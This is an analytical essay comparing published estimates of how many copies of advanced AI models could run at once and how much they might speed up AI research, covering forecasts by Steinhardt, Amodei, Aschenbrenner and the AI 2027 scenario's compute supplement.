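As with Karnofsky's estimate, the number of copies depends on the length of the training run, and this estimate requires a run of 2.4 months or less. Elsewhere in the post, Steinhardt assumes training took up to 1.2 years and calculates that the same organisation could run 1.5 million copies at human speed. With 10^28 FLOP of training, this difference in length changes the estimate sixfold.

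| Length of training run | H100-equivalents at full rated speed | Human-equivalents | Copies at 5 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 months | 1.6 million | 9 million | 1.8 million |
| 100 days | 1.2 million | 6.6 million | 1.3 million |
| 1.2 years | 260,000 | 1.5 million | 300,000 |

The headline figure of 9 million human-equivalents therefore depends on a short training run or on extra chips. Steinhardt thinks an organisation could get extra chips. He estimates that GPT-4's training used only about 0.01% of the world's computing capacity, and that an organisation with strong reasons to do so could run about ten times as many copies of GPT-2030 as its training chips allow.

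Steinhardt's estimate is much lower than Karnofsky's 317 million copy-years mainly because he assumes a hundredth as much training computation. The implied computation needed to run each copy, about 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, is less than twice Karnofsky's figure. Steinhardt says that even with Karnofsky's 10^30 FLOP he would have expected only about 18 million copy-years, close to the 17 million that Davidson's rule gives.

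Steinhardt's and Amodei's estimates are closer than they first appear. A GPT-2030 copy at 5 times human speed would write about 42 tokens per second, slightly faster than the 33 implied by Amodei's footnote. Steinhardt's multiple is lower because he compares the model with the speed of human thinking, while Amodei's 10 to 100 times fits a comparison with human reading and writing. By Steinhardt's measure, about 13 million copies writing at Amodei's speed would equal 50 million people.

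Steinhardt warns against treating the copies as sped-up humans. He expects GPT-2030 to be much better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and its experiments will still take time. He also guesses that a copy will work for the equivalent of several human days before it gets stuck and needs outside feedback. At 5 times human speed, a copy would need feedback every several hours. If 1.8 million copies each needed a check every ten hours, their supervisors would have to make 180,000 checks an hour. He therefore expects the largest effects in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the work. A reader commented on the post that a model that could work reliably for one day on many kinds of task would very soon learn to keep going for weeks or months. If so, the need for supervision would limit the workforce only briefly.

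### Would the training chips be free?

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* (2025) disputes the idea that a company would turn its training cluster over to millions of AI researchers, because a company that wants AI to build better AI needs those chips to train the next model. Its extremely rough guess is that a leading company would use 60% of its computing power to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments.

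The magazine expects AI researchers to compete with experiments for chips, and argues that experiments already limit progress more than the number of researchers does. It quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that ten times more computing power might make the programme five times faster. The magazine concludes that if an AI researcher's ideas were no better than the best human's, the company should run no copies of it.

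On the magazine's split, the company has a third as many chips for experiments as for training. If it used half of the experiment chips to run AI researchers, it could run about 300,000 copies, a sixth of the 1.8 million Steinhardt gets by assuming the training compute is reused. But the chips that serve customers already run copies of the model, and there are twice as many of them as training chips, enough for about 3.6 million copies. The objection is therefore much stronger against a forecast of millions of AI researchers inside one company than against Amodei's claim that millions of copies could run and do all kinds of work.

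Steinhardt has a second estimate that doesn't depend on the training chips. ChatGPT had about 13 million users a day in January 2023, and he assumes that each asked for a few minutes' worth of text, or about 50,000 person-days of text each day in total. With 20 times as much use, the company would produce a million person-days of text a day and would need enough chips to run a million copies at human speed. But those copies would be handling customers' requests, and moving them to research would reduce the company's revenue.

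The conclusion that a company should run no copies also goes too far, because it depends on researchers contributing only ideas. AI researchers could also write code, find errors and design experiments that use fewer chips. And Amodei defines his copies as smarter than Nobel Prize winners, so they would meet the magazine's condition that their ideas be better than a human's.

Amodei agrees that other things can limit what intelligence achieves, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Cells grow at a fixed speed, clinical trials take years, and some questions need data that nobody has collected. He predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold acceleration, even though his definition allows for tens or hundreds of millions of human-equivalents. Because he expects these limits to matter so much,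 his prediction would probably change little if the AI population were several times larger or smaller.

### Why stop at a country?

Ryan Greenblatt, whose own estimate of the number of first AI experts was far lower, complained in a comment on the 2024 essay that Amodei's picture seems to stop at roughly the level of top humans. He reads Amodei as assuming that for five to ten years there will be a million AI systems a bit smarter than the smartest people and perhaps 100 times faster. Greenblatt sees no reason for progress to stop there and expects AI systems to become far more numerous and capable. If AI beats the best human experts in 2027 and whoever is in control moves as fast as possible, he expects energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035.

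Amodei partly answers this in another footnote. He thinks powerful AI will probably help to create even more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because experiments, data and human institutions will still limit the results. He also believes the changes he describes are close to the fastest that society could absorb. These are reasons to expect slower effects on the world, but they don't show that the number or ability of the copies would stay the same. A much larger population of smarter systems might also find ways around many of the limits.

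A reader on the forum LessWrong raised the same problem in response to Amodei's second essay. The reader wrote that humanity could plausibly overcome a threat from 50 million geniuses, but that 50 trillion "supergeniuses" thinking 10,000 times faster than people would make humanity negligible. The reader found it suspicious that the crisis would come when the number of AIs was exactly the size of a country's population.

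By then Amodei had become more confident that AI would speed up its own development. In the January 2026 essay he says that AI is already substantially accelerating Anthropic's work on its next models, and that it may be only one or two years from building its successors on its own. If that happens, the figure of 50 million applies at most to when powerful AI first arrives, and the copies could soon become much more numerous and capable.

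## Aschenbrenner's 100 million automated researchers

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Leopold Aschenbrenner forecasts how many chips will be available to run models in 2027, rather than assuming that a company reuses its training chips. He uses a rental price for the chips and the price of an existing OpenAI model to estimate how much text they could produce. He concludes that these chips could do the work of about 200 million human researchers, or 100 million if half of them go to experiments. He expects a workforce of that size to fit ten years of progress in AI algorithms into one year or less.

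### From chips to researchers

Aschenbrenner gives the whole calculation in a footnote. He counts chips in equivalents of the A100, Nvidia's AI processor from 2020, which is about a third as fast as the H100. He takes the price per token from OpenAI's API, the service software developers pay to use its models.

| Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | "10s of millions" of A100-equivalents | About 30 million |
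| Cost of the chips | $1 per chip per hour | $30 million an hour |
| Tokens per dollar | GPT-4 Turbo at $0.03 per 1,000 tokens | 33,000 |
| Total output | $30 million × 33,000 | 1 trillion tokens an hour |
| Human-equivalents | 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, per person | 167 million, rounded to 200 million |
| Half of the chips | The other half run experiments | 83 million, rounded to 100 million |

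Aschenbrenner gives the number of chips only as "tens of millions," but his figure of a trillion tokens an hour implies 30 million. "Tens of millions" could mean 10 million to 90 million chips, which would give 56 million to 500 million human-equivalents before he sets aside chips for experiments. A trillion tokens an hour is about 280 million a second, close to the output of the far smaller population in *AI 2027*. It is also 24 trillion a day, nearly as much text as a large public copy of the web with the duplicates removed.

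Thirty million A100s are equivalent to about 10 million H100s. Aschenbrenner expected manufacturers to ship tens of millions of H100-equivalents in a single year, around 2026, so one large company could plausibly own 10 million. At his rental price, 10 million H100s would cost about $260 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the annual AI investment he forecast for 2027.

The share of chips he gives to automated researchers is harder to defend. He expects companies to own so many chips because they need them to serve customers, and notes that Meta had only about 45,000 of its 350,000 H100s in its largest training clusters. But he gives half of the chips to automated researchers and half to experiments, which leaves none for customers, whose payments would help fund the chips. A company might accept this for a while if it valued faster research more than revenue. If it gave automated researchers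 only 6% of its chips, the share in *AI 2027*, Aschenbrenner's method would yield about 10 million human-equivalents.

### The API price as a stand-in for chip cost

Because an API price comes from a real service, it reflects the time chips spend waiting for memory or for customers, which can only be guessed in a calculation based on FLOP. But the price also includes the seller's profit, and Aschenbrenner treats the whole price as the cost of chips. If OpenAI charged twice what its chips cost to rent, a dollar of chip time would produce 67,000 tokens instead of 33,000, and the 100 million researchers would become 200 million.

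Margins of that size are plausible, at least in today's market. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, the research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic can earn over $100 billion a year from each gigawatt of recent Nvidia chips by selling tokens through their APIs. Renting the same capacity costs up to $50 billion a year, which is a premium price for chips available soon.

The implied speed of the chips also suggests that using the API price makes the estimate too low. At 33,000 tokens an hour, an A100 writes about nine tokens a second. If GPT-4 Turbo needed 10^12 FLOP per token, as Davidson estimated for GPT-4, the chip would do useful work at only 3% of its rated speed. At the 5% to 30% that Epoch AI assumes for OpenAI, it would write 1.7 to 10 times as many tokens. Profit, idle chips and the cost of reading users' text could all help explain the gap.

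Including the cost of the text that AI researchers read would lower the estimate. API customers pay for what a model reads as well as what it writes, and the original GPT-4 cost half as much per token to read as to write. Aschenbrenner's calculation counts only the cost of writing. At GPT-4's price ratio, a researcher that read ten tokens for each one it wrote would cost six times as much, reducing the 100 million to about 17 million. Storing text that the model has already read would offset some of this reduction. The cost ratio would also vary with the job because, as Epoch AI explains, chips process all of the input in parallel but generate the output one token at a time.

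The price of a worker shows how optimistic the combined assumptions are. Each of Aschenbrenner's automated researchers uses 6,000 tokens an hour, which cost 18 cents at GPT-4 Turbo's price. Half of his chips cost $15 million an hour, the same budget that Greenblatt used to get 5,000 AI experts at $3,000 an hour each. Nearly all of the difference between 5,000 and 100 million comes from their different estimates of what a worker will cost.

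### Will the best models still cost the same per token?

A model that can replace an AI researcher will probably be much larger than GPT-4 Turbo, so Aschenbrenner's use of GPT-4 Turbo's price is valid only if the price per token of frontier models (the most capable available) stays roughly level as they improve.

He bases this partly on past prices. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens at launch. The much better GPT-4 cost $30 per million tokens to read and $60 to write at its 2023 launch. A year later, GPT-4o cost a sixth as much to read and a quarter as much to write. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which roughly matched the original GPT-4 on reasoning tests, was 85 times cheaper than that model to read and 57 times cheaper to write.

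His other argument uses the Chinchilla rule. He measures training in "effective compute", which is computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. He thinks computation is very likely to increase 100-fold between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, and guesses that algorithms will become 100 times more efficient over the same period. Together these would increase effective compute 10,000-fold. Under the Chinchilla rule, model size grows with the square root of effective compute, so models would be 100 times larger. If the better algorithms also make models 100 times cheaper to run, this offsets the increase in size and the price stays level.

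But the Chinchilla rule implies a smaller saving. A 100-fold gain in training efficiency lets a developer match an older model with a hundredth of the training computation. Under the rule, that run would train a model a tenth as large on a tenth as much text, so the computation needed to run the model would fall only tenfold. The 2027 model would then need 10 times as much computation per token, the same increase Davidson assumes when training computation grows 100-fold. *Counting AGIs*, a later study of how many human-level systems could run at once, also describes Aschenbrenner's assumption as more aggressive than Davidson's.

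The missing factor of ten would have to come from savings that apply only to running models, such as training smaller models on more text or serving users more efficiently. Aschenbrenner says there are many such savings, but admits that better training methods don't always make a model cheaper to run. He calls a similar calculation about GPT-3 and GPT-4 "very naive". Without these savings, his estimate falls from 100 million researchers to 10 million.

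The price history is weaker evidence for Aschenbrenner's estimate than it looks. Correcting GPT-3's excessive size helped OpenAI keep GPT-4 affordable, but developers can make that correction only once. The steep price falls after GPT-4 are for models of roughly the same ability, while Aschenbrenner's estimate depends on the price of the best model in 2027.

The price of a fixed level of performance can fall quickly while the best models get more expensive. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a factor of 5 to 10 per year for frontier models, but also finds that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models.

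Some price cuts may also have nothing to do with efficiency. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* points out that competition can push prices down until sellers have no profit left. Such cuts don't help a company that runs AI researchers on its own chips, because the chips produce no more tokens than before.

### A hundred tokens a minute

Aschenbrenner says his human token rate, 100 tokens a minute, is only a rough order of magnitude. It equals about 75 words a minute, less than half the normal speaking rate of 160. At the 500 tokens a minute that Steinhardt and Epoch AI use, his estimate would fall from 100 million researchers to 20 million.

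Aschenbrenner expects future models to write many more tokens per task because they will reason at length before answering. He says his calculation already allows for this by counting each human-equivalent as 100 tokens a minute. That would be true if a model needed only 6,000 tokens to do an hour of a researcher's work, including all its false starts and checking. But he based the rate on how people think and did not measure how many tokens a model needs to finish a job.

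Measurements of that kind give much higher rates. The software tasks in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* imply 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of human work, 17 to 170 times Aschenbrenner's figure. At those rates, the same number of tokens would support 600,000 to 6 million automated researchers instead of 100 million.

### Trading copies for speed

Aschenbrenner also expects that a company could run fewer copies at much higher speeds. He takes the ratio from Steinhardt, who says that one copy of a model running k² times faster can replace k³ copies.

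Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* derives the rule. To produce one token, a model performs a series of multiplications, about 160 for DeepMind's Chinchilla, each using a large table of parameters. The multiplications have to happen in order, but an operator can cut each table into square blocks and give each block to a different chip. Each chip does its part of the multiplication for a batch of copies at once.

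A chip works at full capacity only if its block and batch are large enough. Otherwise it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Suppose the operator makes the sides of each block k times shorter and the batch k times smaller:

- Each chip has k³ times less work to do.
- It works at only 1/k of its full rate because it spends more time waiting.
- It therefore finishes in 1/k² of the time, and each copy runs k² times faster.
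- The model needs k² times as many chips and serves 1/k as many copies, so the number of copies per chip falls by k³.

Replacing k³ copies with one copy that is k² times faster cuts the chips' total output by a factor of k. Aschenbrenner sets k to about 5, so 125 ordinary copies become one copy that is 25 times faster, and total output falls to a fifth. If the copies start at 5 times human speed, they end up at 125 times. He rounds this to about 1 million researchers at about 100 times human speed.

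The speed itself seems achievable. GPT-4 generated 493 tokens a minute in Steinhardt's tests, about five times the rate Aschenbrenner uses for humans. If it ran 25 times faster, it would generate about 200 tokens a second. Steinhardt calculates that a large, well-connected group of A100s could in principle run a model like Chinchilla at about 1,400 tokens a second.

How much total output falls when each copy runs faster is less certain. Moving data adds a microsecond or two to each multiplication however small the blocks are, so the speed gains eventually stop. When a model refers back to a long text, the chips may already be running at a tenth of their capacity because they are waiting for memory. In Dean's example of a thousand specialised chips, making each copy 30 times faster reduced total output about 15-fold, whereas Steinhardt's rule predicts only about a 5.5-fold reduction.

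Aschenbrenner also overstates how far the rule extends. He writes that it works in theory for k of 100 or more, which would make each copy 10,000 times faster. Steinhardt makes this claim about k², so he is confident only of a speed-up of about 100. The discrepancy doesn't matter when k is 5.

### 100 million copies or 100 million human-equivalents?

Aschenbrenner's figure of 1 million fast researchers doesn't follow from his first calculation, which divides tokens by the human token rate to get 100 million human-equivalents. If each copy runs at 5 times human speed, 20 million copies can do that much work. To get 1 million fast researchers, he has to start with about 100 million copies already running at 5 times human speed.

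| Meaning of "100 million" | Before the trade | After the trade, with k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-equivalents | 20 million copies at 5 times human speed, worth 100 million people | 160,000 copies at 125 times, worth 20 million people |
| Copies | 100 million copies at 5 times human speed, worth 500 million people | 800,000 copies at 125 times, worth 100 million people |

Only the first row matches Aschenbrenner's chips. The second would need five times as many tokens as half of his chips can produce. The estimate to use for fast researchers is therefore about 160,000 copies, not 1 million.

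The speed multiple also depends on Aschenbrenner's low human token rate. By Steinhardt's measure of human thinking, GPT-4 in April 2023 ran at about human speed, not five times that. The same trade would then give 160,000 copies that think 25 times as fast as a person and together do the work of 4 million people. Steinhardt's figure of 125 times human speed is for a 2030 model that would write about 1,000 tokens a second, five times as many as Aschenbrenner's fast researchers.

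### A hundred million researchers at 100 times human speed

Later in the chapter, Aschenbrenner predicts 100 million automated researchers, each working at 100 times human speed, soon after AI can automate AI research. That equals 10 billion human-equivalents, which is more than the population of the Earth and 100 times his original estimate. To reach that total, the chips would have to produce 100 times as many tokens of the same quality, because trading copies for speed always reduces total output.

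Aschenbrenner expects the automated researchers to work on this gain first. His evidence is that Gemini 1.5 Flash ran about 10 times faster than the original GPT-4 only a year later, and that this took only a few hundred human researchers. A faster model doesn't necessarily produce more in total on the same chips, so price is better evidence. Flash cost about 29 times less per output token than GPT-4 Turbo, the model in his calculation. If the whole price difference came from efficiency, a gain of the same size would turn 100 million human-equivalents into 2.9 billion, and the company would need a further gain of about 3.5 times to reach 10 billion.

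That much progress isn't absurd for a very large AI workforce, but the company would have to choose how to use it. Aschenbrenner expects automated research to improve algorithms by a factor of 100,000 in a year and so produce superintelligence. If the company uses those gains to afford a more capable model, it can't also use them to make that model 100 times cheaper to run. It could therefore have 10 billion human-equivalents at the original level of ability sooner than 10 billion superintelligences.

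His forecast of "billions" by the end of the decade needs no efficiency gain, because it relies on more chips. With 300 million H100-equivalents, his original method gives about 5 billion human-equivalents, or about half that if half the chips run experiments.

These shifts between copies, people and speeds have made the estimate hard to quote. *Counting AGIs* summarises it as between 100,000 and 100 million, or billions once speed is included. The 100,000 probably comes from Aschenbrenner's remark that a laboratory would have more than 100,000 times the few hundred researchers it has now. He never gives 100,000 as a possible population.

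### Experiments need chips too

Aschenbrenner thinks the most important objection to his argument is that AI research requires experiments as well as ideas. A million times more researchers would have no more chips to experiment on, and might spend most of their time waiting for results. If half of the 30 million chips he assumes were used for experiments, about seven researchers would have to share each A100.

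He accepts that this rules out progress a million times faster, but argues that the automated researchers need only use the chips 10 times more effectively to fit a decade of progress into a year. They could test more ideas at small scale. Human researchers did this with the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, which they first trained on eight chips in a few days. The automated researchers could also avoid failed runs by checking their code thoroughly. Colleagues at AI laboratories told Aschenbrenner that avoiding bugs and choosing only informative experiments would cut the computation needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. And the automated researchers could learn from every experiment the company had run, until they could predict many results without running the test.

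Aschenbrenner says the best counterargument comes from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning and perhaps a thousand people work on frontier algorithms at the leading laboratories, yet the laboratories make most of the progress. Bradbury attributes this to the academics not having enough chips. Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand of the academics are comparable to laboratory researchers, that most worked on other topics until recently, and that they don't know the laboratories' unpublished methods. He adds that Google DeepMind reportedly had far more chips for experiments than OpenAI without progressing much faster.

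These replies explain why academics might contribute little even if chips were not the limit. They don't show that 100 million researchers could get 10 times as much from the same chips, and Aschenbrenner says it is reasonable to be uncertain about this.

His reply doesn't require nearly as many as 100 million researchers, however. He suggests having 1,000 automated researchers each spend the equivalent of a month checking an experiment before it runs, and he expects a future training cluster to be able to run 100,000 experiments a year at the scale of GPT-4. Checking them all this way would take 100 million researcher-months a year, which is full-time work for about 8 million human-equivalents. If his estimate of 100 million were 50 times too high, the remaining 2 million could still give each experiment about 20 researcher-years of checking. They would also outnumber by hundreds of times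 the researchers he estimates a leading laboratory will need to maintain the present rate of progress over four years, which he puts in the thousands.

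## AI 2027's hundreds of thousands of fast research copies

OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, has about as many chips in 2027 as Aschenbrenner assumed, but it runs only 200,000 to 300,000 automated researchers. Each one works far faster than a person, and together they use 6% of the chips. The figures come from a supplement by Dean, one of the scenario's five authors, who calculated how many copies the chips could run based on how fast the chips can read their memory. *AI 2027* also estimates that these workers would speed up AI research by much less than their number suggests.

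### The workforce in the story

In AI 2027, a model called Agent-3 appears in March 2027. It is a "superhuman coder", meaning it can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. A second model, Agent-4, appears in September and is better at AI research than any human, even when it runs at human speed.

| Month in 2027 | Model | Copies | Speed of each copy | Progress in algorithms |
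|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 30 times human | 4 times faster |
| June | Agent-3 | 250,000 | Not stated | 10 times faster |
| September | Agent-4 | 300,000 | About 50 times human | About 50 times faster |

The last column compares the company with one that gets no help from AI. "4 times faster" means that one week of work with AI improves the company's algorithms as much as four weeks without it.

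The 200,000 copies in March count as only 50,000 top coders because each coder is a group of copies. These figures imply four copies per coder, but a note in *AI 2027* puts the average group at the equivalent of roughly eight, some of which may be smaller or more specialised models. With eight copies each, there would be 25,000 coders. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), another supplement to the scenario, also equates 200,000 copies with 50,000 workers, so the 50,000 figure is probably based on four copies per coder.

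In AI 2027, "30 times" describes the speed of both thinking and finishing work. Each copy writes about 400 tokens per second, 30 times the scenario's human thinking speed, and each coder finishes tasks in a thirtieth of the time a top engineer needs. If working that fast takes four copies, they use about 190,000 tokens to do an hour of the engineer's work. Eight copies would use 380,000. Both figures are within the 100,000 to 1 million that Epoch AI's software tasks imply, and far above Aschenbrenner's 6,000.

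The March workforce consists of 200,000 concurrent copies, which match 6 million people in volume of thinking but only 1.5 million in coding work. The 1.5 million figure is the best one to compare with a human staff, though it covers only coding.

### Six per cent of one company's chips

Dean expects the world's stock of AI chips to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. In his forecast, chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year, and factories produce 1.65 times as many each year. He expects the leading company's share of the total to rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20%. The company would then have an average of 7 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027 and 15 million in the last.

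The 6% of the company's compute that runs AI researchers comes to about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2027 and 1 million at the end. This share rises from 1% in 2024 to 4% in 2026, then levels off at 6% because the company would have plenty of research labour but too few chips for experiments. The share for experiments rises from 14% to 35% during 2027.

The 6% is one of the least certain inputs. Dean calls his division of the company's chips a best guess, whereas he describes his forecasts of chip production and copies per chip as uncertain but informed. At 12%, the company would have twice as many AI researchers.

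The scenario's 200,000 copies are only the company's research staff. The company also runs many other copies, and could run more. In early 2027 it uses 20% of its chips to serve customers and 27% to generate training data, both of which involve running models. If those chips ran Agent-3 as efficiently as the research chips do, they would add about 1.6 million copies at 30 times human speed. The real number would probably be lower, because the research copies run on specialised chips that can read memory twice as fast for the same processing power.

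### How many copies fit on a chip

Dean expects the leading company to design its own chip for running models. This imagined chip is very large, with the processing power of 100 H100s and the memory bandwidth of 200, and costs about $600,000. The research share in early 2027 is equivalent to 4,000 of these chips.

His model has 10 trillion parameters. He starts from an estimate of 200 billion active parameters for GPT-4o and multiplies by the square root of a thousandfold increase in training computation. This gives about 6 trillion, which he rounds up to 10 trillion. The figure is "dense-equivalent", meaning that the model takes as much computation to run as one that uses all 10 trillion parameters for every token. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 5 terabytes (TB).

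In each step, a chip reads the parameters once for all the copies that share them, reads each copy's cache of earlier text, and produces one new token per copy. Each copy's speed in tokens per second is therefore the memory bandwidth divided by the amount of data read per step.

This calculation gives the two extremes in Dean's example of 1,000 chips:

| | Most copies | Fastest copies |
|---|---|---|
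| Chips holding each loaded model | 1 | 10 |
| Copies sharing it | 440 | 10 |
| Parameters read per step | 5 TB | 5 TB |
| Caches read per step | 11 TB | About 0.3 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 720 TB per second | 7,200 TB per second |
| Tokens per second for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |

In the first arrangement, the chip spends most of its time reading caches. In the second, ten chips work together and read little besides the parameters, so each step takes a thirtieth of the time. This assumes the ten chips can exchange data fast enough that communication doesn't slow them down.

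The figure of 440 copies depends on a tenfold reduction in the cache, which the supplement gives in a footnote. The main text assumes 20,000 tokens of earlier text and a model with 250 layers, each storing two sets of 50,000 numbers per token at half a byte per number. That comes to 250 gigabytes (GB) per copy, so 11 TB of free memory would hold only 44 copies. The footnote adds a factor of 0.1 for grouped-query attention, a technique in which several parts of the model share one stored record. This reduces the cache to 25 GB per copy and allows 440 copies.

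Without the compression, the first arrangement would run a tenth as many copies at the same speed. The second would lose only about 30% of its speed, because the caches are a small part of the data it reads. The scenario's workforce is between these extremes. Its 200,000 copies of Agent-3 would still fit in the memory of 4,000 chips, but each would slow from 400 tokens per second to at most about 55, which is only four times human thinking speed.

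The length of the text matters just as much. Twenty thousand tokens is about 15,000 words, which isn't much for a researcher working with a large body of code and the results of earlier experiments. A copy that kept 200,000 tokens in context would need a cache ten times larger, which would cancel out the whole benefit of compression.

The chip's memory may also be smaller than Dean says. He lists 17.8 TB, but his footnote describes 360 memory stacks of 24 GB each, which total 8.6 TB. With that much memory, a chip holding the whole model would have room for about 74 copies, not 440. His 2027 forecast would still be feasible, because it needs no more than about 75 copies per chip and spreads the model's parameters over several chips.

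### The quarterly forecast

For the forecast, Dean assumes that the company values more copies and faster copies about equally, and so chooses a point between the two extremes.

| Quarter of 2027 | Inference chips | Model parameters | Copies | Tokens per second each | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million |
| Second | 6,000 | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 | 116 million |
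| Third | 8,000 | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 | 180 million |
| Fourth | 10,000 | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 | 258 million |

The same memory calculation reproduces these numbers. If each group of four chips in the first quarter holds one loaded model and serves 300 copies, each step reads 5 TB of parameters and 7.5 TB of caches. Four chips can read 2,880 TB per second, so each copy gets 230 tokens per second, and the 1,000 groups run 300,000 copies. Groups of six chips reproduce the other three rows to within about 1%, if each copy's cache stays at 25 GB.

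That constant cache explains why total output rises so little. By the fourth quarter the company has 2.5 times as many chips and the model is a fifth of the size, but the chips together generate only 3.7 times as many tokens. The parameters now take up 1 TB of the 10 TB read in each step, so shrinking them further would hardly help. A smaller model would normally have a smaller cache too, so the forecast for late 2027 seems low.

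It may also explain a much larger figure in the supplement's summary. Dean expects the company to run about 1 million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, also on 6% of its chips. That is about 670 million tokens per second, 2.6 times the total for the fourth quarter. A million copies at that speed would need more than twice the bandwidth of the 10,000 chips if each had a 25 GB cache, but the chips would have enough bandwidth if the caches were about 9 GB. He attributes the figure to large gains in algorithmic efficiency but doesn't show how he calculated it, so the quarterly figures are safer to quote.

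The story and the quarterly forecast agree more closely than their numbers of copies suggest:

| | Copies | Tokens per second each | Total tokens per second | Human-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story, March | 200,000 | 400 | 80 million | 6 million |
| Forecast, first quarter | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million | 5 million |
| Story, September | 300,000 | 670 | 200 million | 15 million |
| Forecast, third quarter | 500,000 | 360 | 180 million | 14 million |
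| Summary, end of 2027 | 1 million | 670 | 670 million | 50 million |

In both comparisons, AI 2027 has fewer copies, each running almost twice as fast, and the total output differs by only 10% to 15%. It assumes much the same chips but a different balance between copies and speed. The September figure is harder to achieve than the March one because, with the third-quarter chips and model, the company would have to spread each loaded model over about 18 chips, well above the ten in the supplement's fast example.

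All of these calculations consider only how fast the chips can read memory, but arithmetic speed is also a limit. If the model used 10 trillion parameters for every token, 69 million tokens per second would take 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The company's 400,000 H100-equivalents have a combined rating of 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Chips can do the less precise arithmetic assumed here about four times as fast as their rating, but they would have to run at 86% of that maximum. Chips that run models for users rarely get close to that percentage. At 30% of the maximum, they could support only about 100,000 copies at 230 tokens per second.

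A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token would avoid the problem. Dean mentions a design with 20 trillion parameters, 2.5 trillion of them active, and counts it as equivalent to 10 trillion. It would need about 22% of the chips' maximum speed. The forecast is therefore plausible for a model of this kind, but not for one that uses all its parameters for every token.

### Why so many coders give only a fourfold speed-up

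Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of a superhuman coder requires that the company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI coders as it has human researchers, each finishing tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. That is 900 times as much coding labour, all of it at the level of the best engineer. They estimate that such a coder would make progress in algorithms about 5 times faster, close to the factor of 4 in AI 2027's story.

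The gain is so small because coding is only one part of AI research. People also have to decide which experiments to run, wait for the results and work out what they mean. Once coding takes almost no time, these other steps determine how fast the research goes. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider what a company could do with almost unlimited coding labour:

- It could give most of its chips to the most promising project, because they would no longer sit idle while that team wrote code. They estimate a gain of 1.5 to 3 times.
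- It could redesign projects to use smaller experiments, for a gain of 1.2 to 2 times.
- It could find bugs before an experiment starts and stop failed ones early, for another 1.2 to 2 times.
- It could test more variables in each experiment, for 1.1 to 1.5 times.
- It might lose up to 20% because the coders are copies of one another and share the same blind spots.

Multiplied together, these come to 5.8. The authors settle on 5 and say that it is just a guess.

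AI 2027 forecasts a larger gain, about 25 times, once AI can do all of the research and not just the coding. There would again be 30 times as many workers at 30 times the speed, each as good as the company's best researcher. A list of separate gains like the one above gave 417 times, but AI 2027 rejects that figure as intuitively too high and relies instead on two estimates based on surveys.

The first calculation treats extra speed as a shortage of chips, because researchers who think 30 times faster on the same chips have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought. Six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would progress with a tenth of their present computing power, and their median answer was 60% of their normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced this to 40%, because work at the leading companies depends more on computing power, and extrapolated to 22% for a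 thirtieth. Thirty times the speed at 22% efficiency makes progress about 7 times faster. They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, and roughly halved the result for lack of diversity, which gave 26 times the normal speed.

The second estimate uses a survey in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 AI copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast. They estimated that overall progress would be 1.5 to 20 times faster, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this average because they think better algorithms account for only half of AI progress, then multiplied by the same 2.5 for ability to get about 24.

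The close agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, since both use the factor of 2.5 and each rests on a handful of people. Without the reduction from 60% to 40%, the first estimate would be about twice as high. But every method, including the rejected one, gives a speed-up well below 900.

Most of the uncertainty about the memory calculation has only a modest effect on AI 2027's forecast of research progress, because having 30 times as many workers multiplies progress by only 3. If the same relationship holds for smaller changes, a tenfold error in the number of copies would change the speed-up by a factor of about two.

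The quality of the copies matters much more than the amount of thinking they do. Between March and September, the total amount of thinking in the story rises 2.5-fold, from 6 million to 15 million human-equivalents, while the research speed-up rises more than twelvefold, from 4 to 50. Much of the difference comes from the models' better judgement about which experiments to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one, rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, including a factor of 3.25 from better choices of experiment. In June, when Agent-3 still lacks some of this judgement, OpenBrain has 250,000 copies, but removing its human researchers would still slow its research by half.

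Some critics think even the modest speed-ups are too high. They argue that if AI cannot speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, it cannot make research more than 10 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better choices can get around this limit. If half of the work can't go any faster but each experiment teaches the company three times as much, progress can still more than double. This is a good answer to a strict limit of 10, but it relies on the AI being a better researcher, and adding more researchers of equal skill wouldn't have the same effect. A July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* page makes a similar point, that limits on how much research can happen in parallel could delay very rapid progress even with millions of virtual researchers.

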